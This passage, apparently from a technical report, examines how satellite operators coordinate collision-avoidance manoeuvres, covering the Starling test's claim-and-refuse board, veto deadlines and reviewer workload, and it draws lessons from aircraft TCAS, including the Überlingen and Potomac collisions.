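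Some of these discussions could be automated. *Rules of the Road Applied to Collision Avoidance Autonomy* (Ramos, 2024) describes work by GMV for ESA's CREAM project that applies a set of rules first and leaves the remaining cases to automated negotiation. Ramos estimates that rules can settle 70% to 90% of cases. In the negotiation, each side weighs factors such as fuel, remaining lifetime and the drawbacks of leaving its planned orbit. More than 65% of the trial negotiations ended after one round. At those rates, between 3% and 11% of conjunctions would need more than one round. Flexible proposals did better than rigid ones such as "always you" or "always me". The estimate of 70% to 90% drew on a master's thesis, and none of these figures comes from live operations.

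### Why Starling's designers gave up automatic priority

NASA originally planned to fly its four Starling satellites at 555 km, in the same region as Starlink. SpaceNews reports that the agency's collision analysts advised the mission to go 10 km higher. The two fleets still came close enough to need a common procedure, and from the summer of 2021 NASA, SpaceX and several partners designed one around the screening hub described earlier.

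The three kinds of submission to the hub differ in what follows if screening finds a serious conjunction.

| Submission | Meaning | If screening finds a serious conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | "I am exploring this path" | Only the submitting operator gets the results, and its recorded path stays the same |
| Candidate-definitive | "I will fly this path if it is clear" | The hub rejects the path, keeps the old one on record and informs only the submitting operator |
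| Definitive | "I intend to fly this path" | The hub records the path and alerts both operators |

An operator can also submit several candidate-definitive paths in order of preference, and the hub adopts the first that passes. This helps when a satellite's communications are slow, so there isn't time for many rounds of trial and error.

At first, the designers wanted every operator to submit candidate-definitive paths. The hub would then contain only paths that were clear of each other, and an operator who wanted to change course would have to find a path clear of the others. In effect, the first operator to record a path would have priority.

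They found that a set of paths with no conflicts would not stay that way. Satellites without thrusters drift into other satellites' paths, and the hub can't usefully reject their submissions because they can't change course. In low orbits, changes in air drag also shift predicted paths, so an operator may create a serious conjunction just by updating its forecast.

Priority by order of submission would then punish operators for updating often, which is good practice. Suppose one operator updates its ephemeris every hour and its neighbour once a day. If drag brings their predicted paths together at a random moment, the hourly operator will be the next to submit in about 98% of cases. The hub would reject that update, and the hourly operator would have to move. The neighbour could avoid nearly all the manoeuvres by updating rarely. Requiring everyone to submit at the same interval would remove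 that advantage, but tiny differences in timing would still decide who had to move.

The designers also considered letting the hub choose the better-placed satellite. Every company would have to give the hub details of its fleet that it may regard as secret, and all their governments would have to accept the hub's rules. The hub would also have to keep track of private agreements, such as the one between SpaceX and OneWeb for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits. Newman and Hejduk note that large fleets have agreed among themselves on exceptions even to the widely accepted idea that a satellite passing through a constellation should give way.

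The central body would also be unable to enforce its orders. If an operator refused to move, or a ground station failure kept the order from arriving, the other operator might wait for a burn that never came.

### Claiming and refusing

The final design lets the operators decide which satellite moves. When the hub finds a conjunction that exceeds either operator's threshold, it opens an entry on a shared board. Each operator's response starts as "none", meaning the operator has not taken a position. An operator that changes its response to "claimed" commits to submitting a new path that resolves the conjunction without creating another serious one. The other operator should then avoid changing course until closest approach.

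An operator can give the third response, "refused", without being hostile. Its satellite may have no thrusters or a fault, or the warning may have come too late for the operator to act. The operator may consider the risk too low, or may share its satellites' paths without taking part in avoidance. In each case, the other operator learns that it can't count on that satellite to move.

In a hypothetical conjunction, the operator of a science satellite must commit to a burn 24 hours before closest approach, while the operator of a satellite in an automated constellation can wait until six hours before. The science operator manoeuvres if the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, and the constellation operator does so if it exceeds 1 in 100,000.

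| Hours left | Event | Science operator | Constellation operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The hub calculates a probability of 4 in 100,000 and opens an entry | None | None |
| 30 | The science operator considers the risk too low to act | Refused | None |
| 20 | New tracking raises the probability to 3 in 10,000, but the science operator is now too late to act | Refused | None |
| 12 | The constellation operator takes responsibility | Refused | Claimed |
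| 11 | It submits two paths in order of preference; one would endanger a third satellite, so the hub adopts the other and greys out the entry | Refused | Claimed |
| 8 | A change in drag raises the risk again, the entry reopens, and the constellation operator plans another burn | Refused | Claimed |
| 0 | The satellites pass safely | – | – |

The refusal was useful because it gave the constellation operator more than a day to plan alone. If the constellation satellite's thruster had failed ten hours before closest approach, however, its operator would have changed its response to "refused", and the board would have shown two refusals with neither satellite able to move. If the constellation operator had claimed the conjunction 30 hours before closest approach and discovered the fault at 26 hours, the science operator could still have reconsidered and moved.

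Claiming early also has a drawback, because the other satellite should hold its course for longer. A claim made 12 hours before the conjunction restricts it for those 12 hours, but one made when the conjunction is first predicted could restrict it for a week. A fleet that corrects its orbits daily could not accept many week-long restrictions.

The board also keeps a record of each response, which licensing authorities could later audit. Newman and Hejduk suggest that a single hub, perhaps in a neutral country, could serve many countries because it would not have to enforce their rules.

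### What the flight test showed

The test, called Starling 1.5, was due to begin in January 2024 but was delayed to May because one of the four satellites needed frequent restarts. The plan's targets were to produce screening results in less than a minute, identify nearly all serious conjunctions onboard, and plan a response to nearly all of them. The last two targets could be slightly below 100% because a conjunction usually appears about a week ahead, so the software has several chances to catch it.

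NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service before making the autonomous manoeuvre mentioned in the previous section. Usually, SpaceX moves instead. This shows that a claim of responsibility made through the shared service can lead to an autonomous burn. However, NASA doesn't report results for the three targets, and this was the easiest case for the design because one side volunteered and the other cooperated. A refusal, a reopened entry or two operators who both hold back would be harder to handle.

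The screening service has continued after the test. According to Starlink, more than a dozen operators took part in a closed trial of SpaceX's platform. An operator that adopts the platform should keep its own copy of every claim and refusal, since SpaceX runs the service and will often be the other party to the conjunction.

### Waiting for the other operator

Hejduk and colleagues admit a weakness in voluntary claiming. If one operator must commit 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the second could always avoid moving its satellite by waiting. The first would reach its deadline, see no claim and feel obliged to move.

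The operator with the early deadline can also have the advantage. Suppose a burn costs each operator $1,000 in fuel and lost service, and a collision would destroy both of their $10 million satellites. If the probability of collision is 3 in 10,000, each operator's expected loss is $3,000, so moving is worthwhile. But if the operator with the early deadline is more than two-thirds sure that the other will move later, it saves money on average by refusing. The other operator then has the last chance to prevent a collision, and moving is still worthwhile for it.

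An early refusal is especially effective against an automated fleet with a published threshold, because the fleet's response is easy to predict. SpaceX can act late, yet it is usually the one that moves. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the company's much lower threshold for manoeuvring would also make it move more often. Under voluntary claiming, the more cautious operator makes most of the manoeuvres, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

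The calculation also leaves out the damage that debris would do to everyone else, so waiting looks more attractive to both operators than it should.

Hejduk and colleagues leave it to licensing authorities to issue guidance on dividing manoeuvres fairly. Two operators whose satellites often approach each other need not wait for that guidance. They can agree that each must claim or refuse the manoeuvre before the earlier of their two deadlines. If neither has claimed it by then, the operator that has made fewer burns for the other in the past three months must move. Catalogue numbers could break a tie. The rule could be crude, because it would apply only when the operators failed to settle a case themselves.

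They would still have to decide how soon a claim must lead to a burn. In the example above, the science operator can serve as a backup only if the constellation satellite moves, or at least proves that it can, more than 24 hours ahead. But tracking in the last day makes many burns unnecessary, and the constellation operator would lose that benefit. For a large, well-tracked satellite whose loss would create a lot of debris, an early burn with a backup is probably worth the extra manoeuvres. For two small satellites with poor tracking, it makes more sense to let the constellation operator wait, provided the science operator knows it will not be able to act as a backup.

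## Deciding who may veto a manoeuvre, and by when

After two operators have agreed which satellite will move, someone may still need the power to stop its burn. The rule "a person may veto" doesn't by itself settle what happens if that person is asleep, whether two people have to agree, what they need to see, or what the satellite should do after a veto.

### What silence should mean

Consent and veto both let an attentive person stop a burn, so they differ only when nobody answers. The choice between them should therefore depend on how risky it is to fly a burn that nobody has checked.

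Suppose that 2% of planned burns are harmful, because of a bad ephemeris or a software fault, and leave a collision probability of 1 in 1,000. The other burns leave a probability of 3 in a million. An unchecked burn then carries an average risk of about 2 in 100,000. If nobody responds, the burn should go ahead when the risk of staying on course is 7 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, but not when it is only 1 in 100,000.

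By the same calculation, if a fleet manoeuvres when the collision probability reaches 3 in 10 million, unchecked burns near that threshold can lower the risk only if fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of them are harmful. The real limit is probably looser, because a satellite that can manoeuvre again soon can correct a bad burn. Even so, an operator that lowers its threshold needs better data and software to justify acting without review.

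On the Starling test's shared board, silence neither permits nor blocks a burn. The default response is "none", which Hejduk and colleagues note shows the other operator that no definite plan exists. Neither operator can veto the other's burn. This is sensible, because a veto could let one operator keep the other's spacecraft on a collision course.

### A machine that has to clear the burn

In the Starling test, the screening hub had to clear a burn before a satellite could fly it. Cannon (2023), in *Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission*, presents this as a replacement for negotiation by telephone and email. If the hub doesn't respond, the satellite can't carry out the burn.

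However, the hub checks much less than a person could. It compares the new path with the others in its database and tests the result against a risk tolerance the submitting operator has chosen. It would clear a burn that pointed a telescope at the Sun, or one that led towards a fragment missing from the database. It restrains only operators who have programmed their satellites to wait for clearance, since anyone else can declare a path definitive.

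People therefore still control this gate, but in advance, by choosing the tolerance, deciding which objects the database covers and writing the rule that makes the satellite wait.

The gate's advantage is speed, since the design required an answer within a minute. But a fault at the hub would block every burn in the fleet. An operator could make an exception for conjunctions with a collision probability above 1 in 1,000, letting the satellite manoeuvre on its own calculation if the hub hasn't answered by the last moment when a burn would still help. This exception is safest when the other object is debris. If it is a working satellite, its operator may also have planned a burn, which the hub is meant to reveal.

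### Working back from closest approach

An operator can find the deadline for a veto by working backwards from closest approach. For example, a satellite might have a ten-minute radio contact every six hours and be due to pass a fragment at 20:00. A burn three hours before needs a speed change of about 5.7 mm/s, and later burns need more, so the operator sets the last useful burn at 17:00. A command to stop it must be sent during the last contact before then. If that contact runs from 16:30 to 16:40, and sending and confirming the command takes five minutes, the person with the veto must decide by 16:35.

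The time for the decision also depends on when the information arrives. Suppose new screening results reach the operator at 07:00 and 15:00. In two of the cases below, people on the ground plan the burn in the morning and upload it, ready to run. In the other two, software on the satellite plans it at 15:30.

| Who plans the burn | Last contact before the burn | Newest information the veto holder can use | Time to decide |
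|---|---|---|---|
| Ground team | 16:30–16:40 | Results from 15:00 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Ground team | 14:30–14:40 | Results from 07:00 | Over 7 hours, on old data |
| Onboard software | 16:30–16:40 | Plan received at 16:30 | 5 minutes |
| Onboard software | 14:30–14:40 | None before the burn | None |

In the bottom row, the satellite acts alone, even though the written rule may say "act unless vetoed". With contacts six hours apart and an hour and a half between plan and burn, this would happen about three times out of four. Five minutes is hardly better unless someone is already at a desk looking at the conjunction. The ground team in the second row has plenty of time but misses the new results by about half an hour. An extra contact through another ground station at 16:00 would help that team more than a faster analyst would.

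A person with a veto may be unable to use it even when there is enough time. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reviewed research on airliners and found two ways pilots lose authority they formally have. The computer's reasoning may be too complex for them to judge its plan, or giving the system a new instruction may be too hard. In one study he cites, more than 75% of the override problems pilots reported came from reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. An operator can avoid this second problem by giving the veto holder a single tested stop command, since someone who has to edit a command sequence during a ten-minute contact may well run out of time.

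Olson also warns against making people responsible for a system they lack the authority to control. A mission manager who "holds the veto" in the bottom row of the table is in that position.

### Five hours' notice in late 2025

The best-known argument for leaving people out of the decision comes from SpaceX. In late 2025 one of its Starlink satellites was due to pass about 9,000 m from a satellite whose operator was manoeuvring it without sharing an ephemeris. At that distance the calculated collision probability was zero. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite fired its thrusters, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 m.

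Stargaze detected the change and published a new trajectory to SpaceX's screening platform, which sent out new conjunction messages. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX says this brought the risk back to zero.

The company doesn't give the exact date or name the other satellite. The event is probably the near miss that Breaking Defense reports from December, when a Chinese satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre near a Starlink satellite. Breaking Defense adds that this and other near misses led SpaceX to lower about 4,400 satellites to roughly 480 km, where there is less traffic.

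Another close approach from the same month is easy to confuse with it. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* describes how a newly launched satellite passed about 200 m from Starlink-6079. Jonathan's Space Report, an astronomer's newsletter on launches, dates the approach to about 03:30 UTC on 12 December, two days after the launch, and suggests the object may have been an Earth-observation satellite from the United Arab Emirates. SpaceX blamed a lack of coordination after the launch, so the case does not show how fast a satellite can respond to a late burn.

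SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if it had needed human approval. Whether that is right depends on how long it took to detect the other satellite's burn, which SpaceX does not report.

If detection took half an hour and planning an hour, three and a half hours remained. By the rough formula for early burns, raising the miss distance from 60 m to 500 m would then take a speed change of about 12 mm/s. Waiting another hour for approval would raise this to about 16 mm/s, which is 40% larger but would not rule out the burn. But if detection took three hours, only an hour would remain after planning, and even a short wait could matter.

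Approving a plan that software has already finished should also take far less time than the four hours ESA's controllers took to plan and fly Swarm Alpha's burn.

In this one event, five hours was probably enough time for a person to approve the burn, provided that somebody was on duty. If nobody had answered, a rule requiring consent would have left the satellite on a path with a predicted miss of 60 m. Under a veto rule, the software could have alerted a person, waited 30 minutes and flown the burn if nobody objected. SpaceX's argument is therefore a reason not to require consent, but it doesn't rule out a veto with a deadline.

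Smaller operators now face the same choice. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened its screening platform to outside operators on 25 August. An operator can do little with a warning that arrives on a Saturday night, five hours before a close approach, if someone who works office hours must sign off on its burns.

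### Forty-seven manoeuvres an hour

The number of manoeuvres is a more serious obstacle than the speed of any one of them. SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres for the 182 days to May 2026, or about 47 an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy about eight people around the clock. The previous half-year's total would have needed between five and six.

Eight reviewers would not be enough in practice, because plans don't arrive evenly. A standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and reviews of varying length, gives an average wait of about an hour and 40 minutes with eight reviewers. With ten, it falls to about two minutes. Filling ten posts around the clock would take roughly 50 employees.

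A company with thousands of satellites could pay 50 people, so the workload does not make review impossible. But the reviews might still be poor, or fall behind in a bad week. If a solar storm changed air drag across the fleet and doubled the number of manoeuvres, ten reviewers would fall about 35 plans further behind every hour. After five hours, about 170 plans would be waiting, nearly three hours' work, at a time when predictions were at their worst. The risk of such a backlog is a better argument against universal approval than the late-2025 event.

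But nobody has to review every plan. If the software referred 1% of them to people, there would be about 11 a day, which one person on duty could handle. It could refer the cases that the standing permission reserves for people, such as those with conflicting data or an unusually large burn. SpaceX's report doesn't break down its totals by manoeuvre size or collision probability, so an outsider can't estimate how many Starlink manoeuvres would qualify.

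### When review does more harm than good

A reviewer can block good manoeuvres as well as harmful ones. Suppose again that 2% of proposed manoeuvres are harmful, so that 1,000 proposals include 20 harmful manoeuvres and 980 good ones. A reviewer who blocks half of the harmful ones and 1% of the good ones prevents 10 harmful manoeuvres and 9.8 good ones. If blocking a good manoeuvre does as much damage as allowing a harmful one, the review has almost no net benefit, even without including the expense of the reviewer's salary.

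In general, review breaks even when the harmful share of proposals equals f / (d + f), where d is the share of harmful burns that the reviewer stops and f is the share of good burns that the reviewer stops. With d at 50% and f at 1%, the break-even share is just under 2%. If time pressure cuts d to 25% and nothing else changes, the reviewer prevents only five harmful burns, and review is worthwhile only if more than about 3.8% of proposals are harmful.

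The number of veto holders matters as well. The table uses the same 1,000 proposals and assumes that two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Harmful burns stopped | Good burns stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| One reviewer who catches only a quarter | 5 | 9.8 | −4.8 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can stop a burn | 15 | 19.5 | −4.5 |
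| Two reviewers who must agree to stop a burn | 5 | 0.1 | +4.9 |

On these figures, giving a second person their own veto does more harm than good. Requiring both people to agree on a veto works better because they rarely reject the same good burn. The advantage would be smaller with real reviewers, who share the same data and training. Agreement also takes longer and fails if one person can't be reached, so it suits decisions with hours to spare. A single veto holder is better when only five minutes of radio contact remain.

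The two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. A needless veto is almost harmless when the collision risk is low but dangerous when it is high. A reviewer who stopped 1% of Starlink's good burns would stop about 2,000 in six months. If those burns were all meant to avoid conjunctions just above SpaceX's risk threshold, stopping them would lead to an expected 0.0006 extra collisions. If each conjunction carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be 0.2.

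For this reason, when the probability of collision is above a chosen level, anyone who vetoes a burn should also have to name another response. It could be a different burn, a decision to wait until a stated time, or a decision to stay on course and record the remaining risk. But this requirement could deter people from stopping a dangerous burn. A controller may see that a burn would turn a telescope towards the Sun without knowing which other burn would work.

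The stop should therefore take effect at once, and another response can be chosen later, before the last useful burn. When radio contacts are rare, the alternatives have to be ready in advance. The operator could upload a second burn in a disabled state, so that the controller can cancel the first and enable the second during the last contact.

### What pilots miss when a machine asks for approval

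The rates in these calculations are assumptions. The closest evidence on how well people catch a bad plan comes from research on consent-based arrangements, called "management by consent", in airliner cockpits. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots should have noticed before letting the automation proceed.

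Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction was wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or did the task in an unexpected way. The experiment also examined time pressure, text and graphic displays, and a link that loaded instructions straight into the aircraft's computers.

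The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson's review gives the everyday example of some flight computers that also delete the altitude limits for the descent when pilots enter a new runway. Pilots often don't notice, because they have no reason to look for a change they didn't request.

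Automatic loading also made pilots less aware of their current altitude and less likely to spot an impossible order to "descend" to a higher one. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them responded late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, Olson (1999) found that poorer detection was associated with both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. Telling reviewers to distrust the software is therefore unlikely to be enough.

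Other research in Olson's review points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it against other information. Pilots who used a flight-planning aid often followed its risky suggestions when it had not accounted for where bad weather was heading. In another simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

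These results don't transfer directly to satellites. A reviewer at a desk might do better than the pilots, who also had an aircraft to fly. But the reviewer could easily do worse, because people tend to be poor at watching for rare events. The pilots met a conflict in every descent, whereas each of ten reviewers for the Starlink manoeuvres would see about 38 plans in an eight-hour shift and, at the assumed 2%, usually no more than one harmful plan. Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment also could not measure how often people stop a good plan, which is half of the break-even calculation.

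In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents nevertheless strongly preferred automation that asks for their consent before acting, and most often gave control as the main reason. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation start by itself when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. But time pressure also makes people worse at noticing a bad plan, so pilots may be most willing to let the automation proceed when they are least able to catch its mistakes. In the same survey, 78% said that automation had surprised them at some time.

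Olson and Sarter trace the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Both causes suggest that a satellite's veto holder should see a list of everything the commands will do, including an instrument shutdown or a later burn back to the old orbit, with any differences from the usual sequence highlighted. The screen should also show the collision probability with and without the burn, the age of the tracking data and any new conjunctions. It should give the deadline for a stop command and explain what will happen if nobody sends one.

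To help with prediction, the software could show the conjunction first, ask the reviewer which way the satellite should move and by roughly how much, and only then show its own plan. A reviewer who expected a small burn forwards and sees a large one backwards has a specific reason to examine the plan more closely. This adds a minute or two to each review, which is acceptable for 11 plans a day but not for 47 an hour.

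## What aircraft show about pilots, controllers and automatic avoidance

Most airliners carry a device that plans an avoidance manoeuvre within seconds and leaves the pilots to fly it. Some fighters have a system that flies the manoeuvre itself. Aviation therefore has evidence that satellite operators lack: reports on accidents in which the division of authority failed, and radar records of how often pilots follow the device's instructions.

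### From tracking to a resolution advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort when route planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the US requirement for it to two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. The current version, TCAS II, is compulsory on large airliners and works independently of the controllers' equipment.

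TCAS sends radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS never tells pilots to turn, partly because it can only roughly measure the direction a reply comes from, and partly because airliners can usually climb or descend out of danger more effectively than they can turn.

The software extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures fall below set limits, it issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

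To choose the advisory, TCAS first compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. If both give enough separation, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, according to FAA slides. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example by Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the options are to climb more slowly, stop climbing, or descend at one of two rates.

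These calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. If a level aircraft is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute 25 seconds before closest approach, a pilot who responds as assumed will gain about 460 feet by then. A pilot who takes ten seconds to start will gain only about 335 feet.

ACAS Xa, the planned successor to TCAS for airliners, gives the same vertical instructions but selects them differently. TCAS uses many if-then rules, and changing one can have effects that are hard to predict. For ACAS X, engineers used a computer to work out in advance which response best balances the risk of collision against needless alerts. The system also accounts for a range of possible positions for the other aircraft, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate. Other versions of ACAS X are for drones and helicopters.

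### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

When two aircraft with TCAS II threaten each other, the first to choose a direction sends its choice to the other by radio, and the other must choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction almost simultaneously, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The address is a unique number unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb. The rule is therefore as arbitrary as breaking a tie between satellites by catalogue number, but it works because every TCAS II unit applies it.

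Often only one aircraft in an encounter receives an advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Both aircraft received an advisory in 172 of the 1,084 encounters, or 16%.

Some aircraft fly without TCAS advisories. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with advisories switched off, and 1.4% flew with TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. If these cases occur independently, about 4% of pairs will include at least one aircraft that can't receive an advisory. The other aircraft can still receive one, but it has to treat the first as unequipped.

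### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS and were under the control of the centre in Zurich.

| Time | Instruction or alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic alert in both cockpits | Both crews look for the other aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic | The Tupolev starts down within seven seconds, without acknowledging |
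| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb | The 757 descends; the Tupolev continues its descent |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev continues its descent |
| 21:35:32 | – | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists 71 deaths, everyone on board both aircraft.

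The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot pointed out the TCAS advisory to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The journalist Learmount suggests that the controller's second call may have confirmed their decision to continue descending. The controller didn't know that he was contradicting TCAS, because his screen didn't show its advisories. The 757's crew reported to Zurich that they were descending, but by then the aircraft were converging.

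The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. By the same calculation as before, 36 seconds would have been enough to separate the aircraft by more than 1,000 feet if both crews had followed their advisories. Even if the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757 would have passed roughly 700 feet below it. The Tupolev's pilots had instructions from two sources and followed the one that was not coordinated with the other aircraft.

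Investigators blamed the Ueberlingen collision on shortcomings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they also criticised the Tupolev's crew. Because the rule was unclear, that crew had to decide within seconds whether the controller or TCAS took priority.

### What changed after the collision

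The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later made explicit that a pilot who receives an advisory must follow it at once, even if a controller has said otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once informed, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. IATA, the airlines' association, likewise instructs pilots in its guidance to follow the advisory, tell the controller and then return to the cleared altitude.

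A pilot may refuse a collision avoidance advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a mountain or causing a stall. American guidance is looser and also lets a crew decline if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. According to FAA text quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

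Under the FAA manual reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, the controller's normal responsibility resumes when the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude and course, the controller has issued new instructions, or the crew has reported that the manoeuvre is complete.

Engineers changed the software too. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a flaw in version 7.0. If one crew did the opposite of its advisory and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as they did at Überlingen, the software failed to reverse the advisories. Version 7.1 can detect that one aircraft isn't complying and reverse the other aircraft's advisory. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before closest approach, so that both advisories have time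 to work.

Researchers also studied whether controllers should see advisories on their screens. The journalist Kaminski-Morrow reports that in fewer than 40% of documented cases, controllers learned of an advisory before the aircraft had noticeably changed course. A data link could let them detect 95% of advisories. Controllers would then be less likely to contradict one, but the rule on whom the pilot must obey would stay the same.

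### How often pilots follow the advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, from data covering more than nine million flight hours. They judged the pilots' responses by two methods. In Method A, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed by a fixed time. Method B also allowed for the five-second delay and the assumed acceleration.

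| Result | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, by Method A | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, by Method B | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too slow or too weak, by Method B | 31.4% | 28.4% |

Method A can class a pilot as non-compliant even when the pilot responds exactly as TCAS's designers assumed. If an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to climb, such a pilot will be climbing at only about 450 feet per minute after eight seconds, and Method A requires at least 1,200. The international federations of pilots and controllers warned in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the instruction, but this figure also comes from Method A, which Michalski and Drozdowski think may over-count such cases. Under Method B, about 5% of responses to climb or descend instructions were in the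 opposite direction.

Compliance was low even by the more generous method. For instructions to climb or descend, it never exceeded 33% by either method, whether measured after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. When TCAS strengthened or reversed an instruction, more than half of the crews did not respond correctly. Airline pilots generally did better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft. The radar data are limited because the trackers update only every four seconds, but correct responses left more vertical distance between the aircraft.

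The best source on why pilots do not follow advisories is EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey, since Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. The survey drew 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. About 36% had received at least one advisory in the previous five years, and 15% of these said they had not followed one. In more than 70% of the cases without a valid reason, pilots explained that they could see what they took to be the other aircraft.

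From a survey, EUROCONTROL concluded that pilots probably don't follow about 11% of advisories. In the radar data, roughly 45% of responses fell short, but the two figures probably measure different things. By Method B, about 86% of crews had followed the advisory or were moving weakly in the right direction after eight seconds. The remaining 14% is close to the survey's 11%. Many pilots who responded too slowly or too gently may well believe they complied, so an operator that relies on their reports would miss most of the problem.

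Relying on sight is risky because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and can't know what instruction the other crew has received from TCAS. Pilots may also distrust an instruction that looks wrong from the cockpit. In one incident EUROCONTROL describes, a crew ignored an instruction to descend because the other aircraft was climbing from below and they thought descending towards it would increase the danger.

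False alarms make this distrust worse. TCAS can issue an advisory when an aircraft is climbing fast but is about to level off 1,000 feet below another, as its controller intended. IATA therefore advises pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute when they are within 1,000 feet of their assigned altitude. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) attributes poor compliance to a mismatch between the pilot behavior assumed in TCAS's design and that of real pilots, who weigh each advisory against the false alarms they have experienced.

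### Autopilots that fly the advisory

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory, but the pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. If the autopilot is off, the pilots fly the manoeuvre by following the flight director, a display that shows them how to steer.

Ordinary TCAS in effect requires the pilots' consent, whereas the automatic function leaves them only a veto or an override. The automatic function can also respond sooner. In the earlier example of an instruction to climb 25 seconds before closest approach, an autopilot that started after one second would gain about 560 feet, 100 feet more than a pilot with the reaction time TCAS assumes.

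EUROCONTROL identified this automatic function as the only measure in the cockpit that could reduce the consequences when a crew doesn't follow an advisory correctly. It based that judgement on an analysis of possible scenarios rather than a comparison of flights with and without the function. Airbus also presents the function as a remedy for poor compliance, but it has a commercial interest because it sells the aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they compared aircraft types rather than aircraft with and without the function, so their data can't show whether the function helps.

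In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested an automatic response. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Training helped, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. The automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, where an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may have taken over because the manoeuvre looked dangerous, which would mean that automation helps least when pilots find the instruction hardest to believe. The published summary does not give a reason.

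Airbus has a second function that adjusts how an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude to prevent needless advisories. This function probably deserves as much attention as the automatic response, because pilots who receive fewer false alarms have less reason to doubt a real one.

### No advisory over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner descending towards Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's crew received a traffic alert but no advisory, because TCAS II suppresses all advisories below about 900 feet above the ground during descent. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that TCAS II had worked as designed.

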